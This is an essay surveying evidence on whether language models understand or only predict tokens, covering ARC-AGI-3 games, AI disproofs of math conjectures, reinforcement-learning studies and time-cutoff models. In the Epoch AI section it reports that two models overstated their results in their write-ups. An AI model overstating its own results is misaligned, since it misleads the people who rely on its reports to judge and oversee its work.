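GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. ARC Prize found that it described the games in compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the current state and planning moves. These notes come close to a world model in the strict sense, since they track the situation as it changes and guide the next action. A model can describe its own method wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it added numbers. But under the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra carries only its notes from one move to the next, so it has to rely on them for anything the screen doesn't show.

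Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted much of this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system looked pretty impressive and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds symbolic world models, which he had long argued AI needs. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

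The critic's best explanation is that this type of task was no longer new by September. ARC Prize had published sample games, and developers could have trained their models on many similar ones, which by Chollet's own standard would make a high score less impressive. With specialised training, even a small model that nobody would call generally intelligent can score well. Faisal mentions one with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 36 percent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test.

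Even so, practice on similar games can't teach a model the rules of an unpublished one, which it has to discover during play. The scores are therefore strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat familiar patterns, but weaker evidence that models would do as well at a completely different type of unfamiliar task.

### Answers that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics protect best against contamination because they have no published answers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The table shows some arrangements of 10,000 points.

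| Arrangement | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| A straight row with a spacing of 1 | 9,999 |
| A 100 × 100 grid with a spacing of 1 | 19,800 |
| The same grid shrunk to a spacing of 1/5 | 56,248 |

The last arrangement does better because 5² = 3² + 4². Two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other. Erdős showed that, with suitable spacing, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

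In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In eighty years, nobody had published an arrangement that beat Erdős's by enough to disprove the conjecture. A system that only retrieved what people had written would have found the conjecture and many partial results in its favour, but no disproof.

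The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case, because anyone who knows some algebra can check the answer. It concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, you can undo the function that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the first one. A counterexample needs a constant non-zero determinant and two different points that the function sends to the same place, because no function can send that place back to both points.

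By July 2026, someone had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, meaning by trying functions until one works. If the counterexample had already been in print, mathematicians would have known that the conjecture was false, so Fable probably didn't copy it from its training text.

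The models probably combined known techniques, as mathematicians usually do, and critics can still call this interpolation, like the combination of sorting and pirate talk in Chollet's example. But if combining familiar ideas can settle a question that specialists had failed to settle for decades, calling it interpolation doesn't identify a limitation.

A better objection is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. A proof can be checked, so a model can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Success there may not carry over to work where nobody can check the answer quickly. A model's abilities can also be very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3's simple games that OpenAI was puzzled. The low score turned out to be mostly due to the set-up, but anyone who had seen only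 one of these results would have badly misjudged how the model did on the other task.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested a kind of invention that takes longer to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to devise a better way of training AI systems, and compared their attempts with a recent method by human researchers that the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars.

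GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

This is the strongest recent result for the critic. The models had learned a great deal about training methods, and the task was close to a subject on which there is plenty of text. They could apply what was known but contributed little of their own. The result also shows why contamination matters. The newer models did better because they had already learned the method, and a reader unaware of this would mistake their scores for progress in invention.

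The defender can reply that it is a single task, and that most human experts would also fail to invent a better training method on demand. The quick-probe assumption also doesn't require a winner to be an inventor. These replies are fair, but they don't explain the contrast with mathematics. One possible reason is that mathematics gives clearer and faster feedback. A mistake in a proof shows up as soon as someone checks the step, while a training experiment costs money, takes time and gives a noisy result, so a researcher needs good judgement about which ideas to try. Marcus expects recent models to do best where answers can be verified, which fits both results. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to focus its next test, ARC-AGI-4, on tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

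### Practice and talent

In 2023 Sutskever argued that good prediction requires understanding. In a second interview in November 2025, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was much more critical of what models learn, saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this a very fundamental problem. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first one.

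Sutskever explained the contrast between high test scores and such failures by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that developers take inspiration from the public tests when choosing what to train on, which would raise scores more than the models' general ability.

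He did not think evolution could fully explain why people learn so much faster than models. It may have prepared us to see and move, which would help a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models do. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

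These remarks are consistent with his earlier argument about what good prediction requires. They are about how much data a network needs before it predicts well, and how reliably it then applies what it has learned. Someone can therefore accept that models have learned a great deal about the world and still agree that they learn inefficiently.

ARC-AGI-3 came out four months after the interview and provides a partial answer to it. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the games in fewer moves than a typical person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always need far more examples than people. But it had already been trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and possibly on a great many practice games.

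Patel suggested in the interview that pretraining may amount to 10,000 hours of practice in everything at once, which takes no extra effort because the material is already on the web. If so, a model could do well on almost any subject an interrogator is likely to raise without having the second student's talent. Dennett's assumption is about what the winner of the game can do, however much practice it needed, so a model with that much practice would satisfy it if its abilities also extended to questions the practice did not include. The mathematical results show that this sometimes happens, but Epoch AI's test shows that it can fail even in a field the models are well trained in.

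## Whether the credit belongs to next-token prediction

The systems that discover game rules and settle open problems do more than predict web text. After pretraining, their developers trained them on problems with checkable answers, had them write out long reasoning before answering, and often connected them to other software. If this later training produced most of the ability, predicting text deserves less of the credit, and the criticism that prediction is a trick applies to only part of the system.

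### One problem, before and after later training

A problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, concerns a town of 900 people. In the town, 195 people own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. 437 people own exactly two of these things, and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

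The four ownership figures add up to 2,024, which is 1,124 more than the number of residents. Someone with two things adds one to this excess, someone with three adds two, and someone with all four adds three. If x residents have all four, then 1,124 = 437 + 2 × 234 + 3x, so x is 73.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the problem to the base model Qwen2.5-7B many times and printed one answer that reached 73. The model first got a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second try ended in the false equation 900 = 1,924, so it started a third time. In the final calculation it used 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the mistakes cancel.

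Reinforcement learning on checked answers starts from attempts like this one. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The program then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

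If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. Training makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. Because only the final answer is graded, an answer whose mistakes cancel out would get full marks. But mistakes rarely cancel out, so over thousands of problems careful arithmetic is rewarded more than careless arithmetic.

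DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model went from solving 15.6 percent of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt to solving 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives. According to DeepSeek, the model developed these new strategies by itself. However, Qwen's base model had already caught an impossible result and started over without any such training. Yue and colleagues tested a version of that model after reinforcement learning, and it could solve the candy hearts problem too.

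A network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so long written reasoning helps by letting it write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems that need more successive steps than a single pass allows. They also cite evidence that the quality of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on nonsensical steps. The written steps can therefore help even if they don't accurately record how the model found the answer.

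A model with tools can pass some of the work to other software. For the candy hearts problem, it could write a one-line program, have a computer run it and read the result. That would prevent the arithmetic mistakes, but the model would still have to find the equation.

### Counting successes over many attempts

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92).

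Suppose a test has two such problems, and training raises the success rate on one to 80 percent but lowers the rate on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 1 to 40 percent, while pass@256 falls from 92 to 50. The trained model is much more useful, although it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. The table shows its results on unseen problems from the same collection, Omni-MATH, and on MATH500, an easier test.

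| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Given many attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do.

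AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some of these successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the successful answers to the hardest remaining ones. They found valid reasoning from the base model on five of six problems and from the trained model on four of six. The candy hearts answer, which they present as correct, suggests that such judgements can be generous. But the pattern was the same in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

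Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models, which already wrote long reasoning. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5 percent of those solutions held up when resampled or read.

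These results are easy to overinterpret. Every possible text has some tiny probability, so with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct proof. A solution is usefully "already present" only if it turns up within a realistic number of attempts. A pupil who hands in 256 answers, one of them right, without knowing which, can't solve the problem. An interrogator in Turing's game gets one answer to each question, so for the abilities Dennett had in mind, turning a rare success into a reliable one is a large gain.

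### Gains beyond the base model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary reinforcement learning adds so little at the limit of a model's ability. If all the answers in a group of attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. To get beyond the base model's ability, researchers need another way to produce the first correct answers.

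Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, did this with partial credit. They invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the solutions could not have been in any training data. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only perfect programs had no effect. They then gave credit for each test case that a program passed, and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward once the model had made some progress. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved less than 1 percent of the problems. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it could eventually solve all of them.

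This is strong evidence that later training can produce an ability that the base model, for practical purposes, lacked. In other tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of skills, but they mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics, with accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

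Cai and colleagues supplied the first successes by showing the models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for 20 problems in each of three rounds. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the success rate at every number of attempts. But learning from worked solutions in this way is itself next-token prediction on better-chosen text, so it would be odd to count these gains as evidence against what models can learn from prediction.

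The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying it directly to base models partway through pre-training improved both pass@1 and pass@32, the shares of questions solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32. After the models had been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made them succeed more often on questions they could already solve.

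Qu (2026) therefore argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models knew two operations, f and g, but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught them to compute f(g(x)). In Qu's own experiments, some models could do every step but learned nothing, because they never happened to put the steps together during training.

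Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles produced no new method in any of them. The two versions trained on one method levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent correct, while the version trained on both learned which to use for each puzzle and got at least 95 percent right.

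These experiments suggest that pretraining supplies most of the steps and later training selects, combines and strengthens them. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights and received far less training than the leading commercial systems, so the division of credit may be different in those systems. New combinations of steps can also be very valuable, as the mathematical results showed.

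### "Just a next-token predictor"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that language models can't really be reasoning because they were trained to predict tokens and so do nothing else. The argument doesn't address these experiments, and Millière and Buckner say it makes two mistakes. It ignores the later training, which optimises models for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

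It is a mistake to infer that a system is simple because its training objective is. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and one result was a brain that can do algebra. They admit that the cases differ, since our ancestors competed for resources in a world perhaps richer than web text. The comparison therefore shows only that a simple objective can produce a complex system, not that next-token prediction did.

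The comparison with natural selection also helps in interpreting the experiments on reinforcement learning. Natural selection can only favour variants that already exist, yet by doing so repeatedly it produced eyes and wings. The objection that reinforcement learning only selects is therefore weak if selection can build on its own results. Partial credit made this possible in Sun and colleagues' experiment, much as a slightly better eye is useful before a perfect one exists. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, however, longer training reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

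Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare explaining LLMs by next-token prediction alone to explaining all of evolution by genes alone. They imagine one model trained on baseball and another on baking. Both predict tokens, so that description can't explain why only the second gives good advice on whisking an egg. The explanation has to include what each model has learned.

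They also argue that later training changes what a system is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started improving it for play. WD-40, in their view, is still a product for displacing water, because its makers never adapted it for its popular use as a lubricant. But WD-40 does lubricate, and under Dennett's assumption an ability counts equally whether or not anyone trained for it.

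In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider a stronger version of the argument, which adds the premise that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to establish this premise. The addition studies described earlier suggest that token prediction alone would leave much unexplained. "It predicts the next token" is true both of a model that has stored every sum and of one that adds by representing numbers on circles, but only the second can use the same neurons to work out a date.

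### The objective as evidence

Critics have a better argument than saying that a model "just" predicts the next word. A training objective is evidence about which solutions a system is likely to learn, even though it doesn't determine them. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that the objective and the data plausibly constrain what a model can learn. Biologists reason the same way when they expect animals to be good at finding food and bad at problems their ancestors never faced.

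McCoy and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, from the training objective alone, that language models would be biased towards probable answers. They found that bias in GPT-4 and, in a weaker form, in o1 after reinforcement learning. The prediction loss gives little reward for an inference that is rarely needed when a shortcut usually works, so a critic may reasonably expect shortcuts until someone shows otherwise.

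Reinforcement learning changes this expectation without removing it. A shortcut that gives a plausible but wrong number lowers the prediction loss a little but earns no reward from a checker, so this later training puts more pressure on a model to get the whole calculation right. But a checker that tests only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Either way, how a model was trained is evidence about what to expect from it, and results from tracing its mechanisms or testing it on altered problems should count for more.

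### If later training did most of the work

If most of the general ability does come from later training, predicting web text would not be enough for intelligence, but it would still supply what the later training needs. A network with random weights would write gibberish, so it would never earn a reward or improve. Yue and colleagues make this point by contrasting language models with programs that learned Go from scratch, which has far fewer possible moves than there are possible texts.

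The critic's argument also weakens if "next-word prediction" refers only to the first stage of training, because calling that stage a cheap trick doesn't explain how the finished systems solve hard problems. The critic would have to show that the later training also produces tricks, such as methods that satisfy a checker but fail on slightly different problems.

Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B before the first models trained to reason at length, yet with the persona prompt it won most of its five-minute games against the Prolific participants. If general ability arrived only with the later training, this model won without it, which Dennett assumed no machine could do. His defender could answer that five minutes of small talk is not the test "well used", or that pretraining had already given the model much of the ability. The second answer gives next-token prediction a good part of the credit.

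## What evidence could decide between the two descriptions

Two people could agree on how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and still disagree about whether the model is intelligent. An experiment can show who is right if they expect the model to do different things, but not if they expect the same things and only use the word "intelligent" differently.

### Facts or a word

One way to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or only about the word "intelligence" is to have a supporter of each description forecast test results without using the word. A commenter on Leiter Reports compares "human intelligence" to "game", a word that the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought had no single definition, although everyone can use it. The commenter imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People could argue for years about whether this is a game, even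 though they all know what the aliens do.

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way.

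Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

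Some of the objections on Daily Nous are about what the word "intelligence" means. The commenter Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner and Chen's group agree on this point about the models, so testing a model could not settle their disagreement.

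The quick-probe assumption is easier to test because it concerns what a winner of Turing's game can do. Someone who expects a fluent model to fail on unusual questions will predict different results from someone who doesn't.

### Whether it matters how the system was built

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who made the earlier comparison with imitation fruit, replied to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous. He argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, so we should use everything we know, including how the system came about. He said no level of performance could by itself persuade him that a system is intelligent, because a lookup table could perform just as well. He also cited language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models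 are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we do know that language models operate by statistically optimising token prediction. He thinks this is enough to explain what they do. In his view, establishing that a system was intelligent would require showing that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

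No machine could meet this condition. Every answer a language model gives follows from its weights, its input and perhaps some random numbers, and that would be true even if the model were highly intelligent. A brain's answers presumably follow from its neurons in the same way. The principle also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because it describes how training sets the weights, not what the trained weights compute.

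Maudlin's point is better, and the neurobiologist Gilestro accepts a version of it in *The Mimicry Trap*. He grants that a system's history is real evidence, but asks how much it should still count once there is a lot of evidence about what the system does and how it works inside. He imagines finding one of today's language models on an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of how anyone made it. He expects that many people would be more willing to call it intelligent than they are now.

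### Explaining away success and failure

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine whether general arguments can debunk the idea that language models have mental states. They distinguish what they call the robustness strategy, which appeals to a model's failures, from a strategy that appeals to the causes of its behaviour, as Maudlin and Vannacci do.

According to the robustness strategy, a model that has an ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the ability.

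Grzankowski and colleagues accept a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only when lacking the ability is the best explanation of the failure. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the way it receives the word explains the mistake better than an inability to count does.

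People also make systematic mistakes about things they know, so such a mistake doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy is decisive. They think it is reasonable to attribute undemanding mental states such as knowledge and belief to a model until there is good evidence against it, but they advise more caution about consciousness.

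An explanation for a failure also needs testing. If tokens caused the model to miscount the letters in "strawberry", it should count correctly when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. If it still fails, the explanation was wrong. Without checks like this, a defender can explain away any mistake by saying that something prevented the model from showing an ability it has.

### Naming a test in advance

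Gilestro accuses some critics of a similar fault, which he calls the mimicry trap. A critic falls into it by assuming in advance that a certain kind of thing can't have an ability. When such a thing behaves as if it had the ability, the critic calls the behaviour imitation, so no evidence can count against the assumption.

To find out whether a critic is in the trap, Gilestro asks what a system would have to do before the critic conceded that it was no longer mimicry. The answer has to meet three conditions:

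1. It describes a test that someone could actually run, with a measurable outcome.
2. The same result would count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
3. The critic commits to it before seeing the result.

The Winograd schemas met all three conditions, yet after models passed them, two of their designers concluded that the schemas had been a poor test. Gilestro allows that revising one test can be a reasonable response to what people have learned. He becomes suspicious only when critics reject every test that a machine passes.

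His strongest claims are about language models in working systems with tools, memory and feedback, and he claims very little for base models. So someone who thinks next-token prediction by itself produces only tricks could agree with much of what he says.

Defenders should also have to say what failure would convince them that the performance was a trick. They often respond to failures by saying that people make mistakes too, that the image component is weak, or that the test set-up held the model back. Each of these has sometimes been true, and the set-up did explain most of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. But if a defender can use such replies after any failure, no evidence can count against their view, which is the same problem the critic has in Gilestro's trap.

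A defender could instead agree, for example, that a model can recite a rule but has not learned to use it if it states the rule correctly but usually answers incorrectly when the correct answer under the rule differs from the familiar one. The questions would have to be short, use only text, not depend on individual letters, and be easy for people who know the rule.

### How much a result should change someone's mind

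Bayes' rule shows why it matters to commit in advance. Consider two explanations of a system's good answers. Either it has a consistent model of the subject, or it has many narrow rules that work on familiar text. After a test result,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result given a consistent model) / (chance of the result given narrow rules)

Suppose a critic gives the first explanation a probability of 20 percent and a defender gives it 80 percent. Researchers then remove every mention of a card game from the training data, train a model, show it a short rulebook and ask about unusual situations in the game. The numbers in this table are made up.

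| Result | Chance given a consistent model | Chance given narrow rules | Critic moves from 20% to | Defender moves from 80% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chats fluently about everyday subjects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% | 80% |
| It answers the unusual questions about the game correctly | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 96% |
| It gets them wrong | 0.40 | 0.90 | 10% | 64% |

For the critic in the second row, the old odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 0.60/0.10, or 6, gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent. In the first row, the two chances are equal, so the odds don't change. More fluent conversations would not help decide between the two explanations, because they are equally likely under both.

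Either side can also easily cheat by changing its estimates after seeing the result. If the model succeeds, the critic could decide that narrow rules had a 0.60 chance of success all along, and so stay at 20 percent. A defender could do the same after a failure. Writing the numbers down before the test prevents this.

Gilestro proposes a Bayesian version of the imitation game in which behaviour changes the odds, while a system's training and internal workings help set the starting odds. But training also affects how much a given behaviour should count. In 1985, someone might have given narrow rules a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing fluent conversation on any subject. Such a conversation would then have multiplied the odds by 950. For a system trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, the factor may be close to 1. Maudlin's objection is right on this point. The same training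 does much less to explain correct answers about a card game that the training data never mentioned.

### Rival predictions

Gilestro describes a bumblebee experiment that shows what a good test looks like. Bees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When they later had a choice of balls, they rolled a closer one. Bees that were merely copying would have rolled the ball they had seen move.

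For language models, the two explanations make different predictions about at least four kinds of test.

| Test | Narrow rules for familiar text | A consistent model of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a topic from the training data, then explain its basics in the prompt | Right only when a question closely resembles an example in the explanation | Also right about cases the explanation doesn't mention |
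| Reword a question without changing its meaning | The answer often changes, even if the question is easy | The answer stays the same, apart from occasional slips |
| Edit one fact in the model's internal state | Only some of the answers that depend on it change | All of them change to fit |
| Vary how rare the text is and how hard the problem is, separately | Errors follow rarity | Errors follow difficulty |

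These predictions apply to tricks that rely on surface cues or similarity to familiar examples. Discoveries by a model are a better test of whether it only passes on what people wrote. If "trick" means using words without meanings, there may be nothing to test.

The first test should use questions whose answers can be worked out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) repeats a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. Nobody can deduce that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but anyone who understands decimals can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen those numbers before. If a topic is missing from the training data, a model's failure to supply an arbitrary fact about it is no evidence of a trick.

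The leading models are usually but not always consistent when a prompt is reworded, which falls between the two predictions. Editing a model's internals has worked in several cases. In one experiment described by Millière and Buckner, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity made it worse at matching verbs to subjects. A stricter test would check many consequences of one edit. After replacing Texas with California inside a model, researchers could ask for the state's time zone and the ocean on its coast as well as its capital.

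Rare problems are usually also difficult, so the last test needs problems that separate rarity from difficulty. For example, a model could be asked to add two ten-digit numbers in base ten, which is familiar but takes many steps, and to add 5 and 6 in base nine, which is unusual but takes few. If it can do only the first, its errors follow rarity. People also do better with familiar material, so researchers should give them the same problems for comparison.

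### Learning a topic that is missing from the training text

Training a model only on old text is an easy way to remove whole topics from its training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. The old text contains no modern programming languages, so they tested whether models trained on it could learn to write Python from a few example functions in the prompt. Each model had 100 tries at every problem.

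The models trained on old text improved slowly as the researchers scaled them up, but they did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

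Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model made the right change without having been trained on text about programming, but it was a change of one character, in one of a hundred tries. Overall, the results are closer to the predictions in the table for narrow rules.

But the model had other disadvantages, including many errors in its training text, because software had transcribed the old books from scanned pages. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on versions typed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A better control would be a third model trained on modern web text without any code. If that model also failed at Python, the old text's other defects could not be the reason.

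The experiment with subjects and verbs described earlier also used a filtered corpus and favoured the defender, but it tested a single rule of grammar rather than a whole language like Python.

### Asking a model from the past for later discoveries

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915.

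*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a report in *Nature*, describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that physicists of the time could not explain. For general relativity, he added Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the observations.

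Both sides should have expected this failure. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on old text, including one called GPT-1900 that appears to be Hla's. Before any further training, GPT-1900 scored 24 percent on hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that can't answer school questions won't discover relativity, whichever explanation of language models is right. A success would be more informative, provided nobody had given away the answer. The lift was one of Einstein's own steps towards the theory, so including it was already a large hint.

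Later knowledge can also leak into the training text through wrongly dated documents, modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that their model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. To reduce such leaks, Luo and colleagues heavily filtered their texts from 1700 to 1913. They also trained their model to answer questions using almost only words from old source passages, because examples written by a modern chatbot would have introduced modern ideas.

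To check the cutoff, the researchers measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed comparatively little over time. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly worked. The result doesn't help decide between the two explanations, since both predict that a model will assign lower probabilities to events missing from its training text.

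### Discoveries made after a modern model's cutoff

Researchers can test current models on discoveries that came after their training data. *InquiTree* (2026) gave AI agents research problems taken from 30 papers. The agents did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs, which *InquiTree* takes as evidence that the agents are good at retrieving and combining knowledge but not at extending it. The newer papers might also have been harder, so a fairer comparison would use pairs of papers that specialists rate as equally difficult, one from before the cutoff and one from after.

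Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the training data to see what makes discovery more likely. Their theory uses an old method for estimating how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next bird has about a 20 percent chance of being a species new to her. Similarly, if 20 percent of the statements in a model's training data occur only once, and the model's probabilities match the facts well, it will assign roughly 20 percent of its probability to statements that are not in the data.

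Most unseen statements are false, but some are plausible enough to be worth considering. If each of these has at most a probability β of being true, and μ is the share of statements that occur once, then

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (μ + calibration error + sampling error)

With β = 0.3, μ = 0.2 and negligible errors, at most 6 percent of the model's statements would be discoveries. If exactly 30 percent of the plausible candidates it proposes were true, it would propose seven false ones for every three discoveries. On this theory, a model that makes discoveries must also make false guesses.

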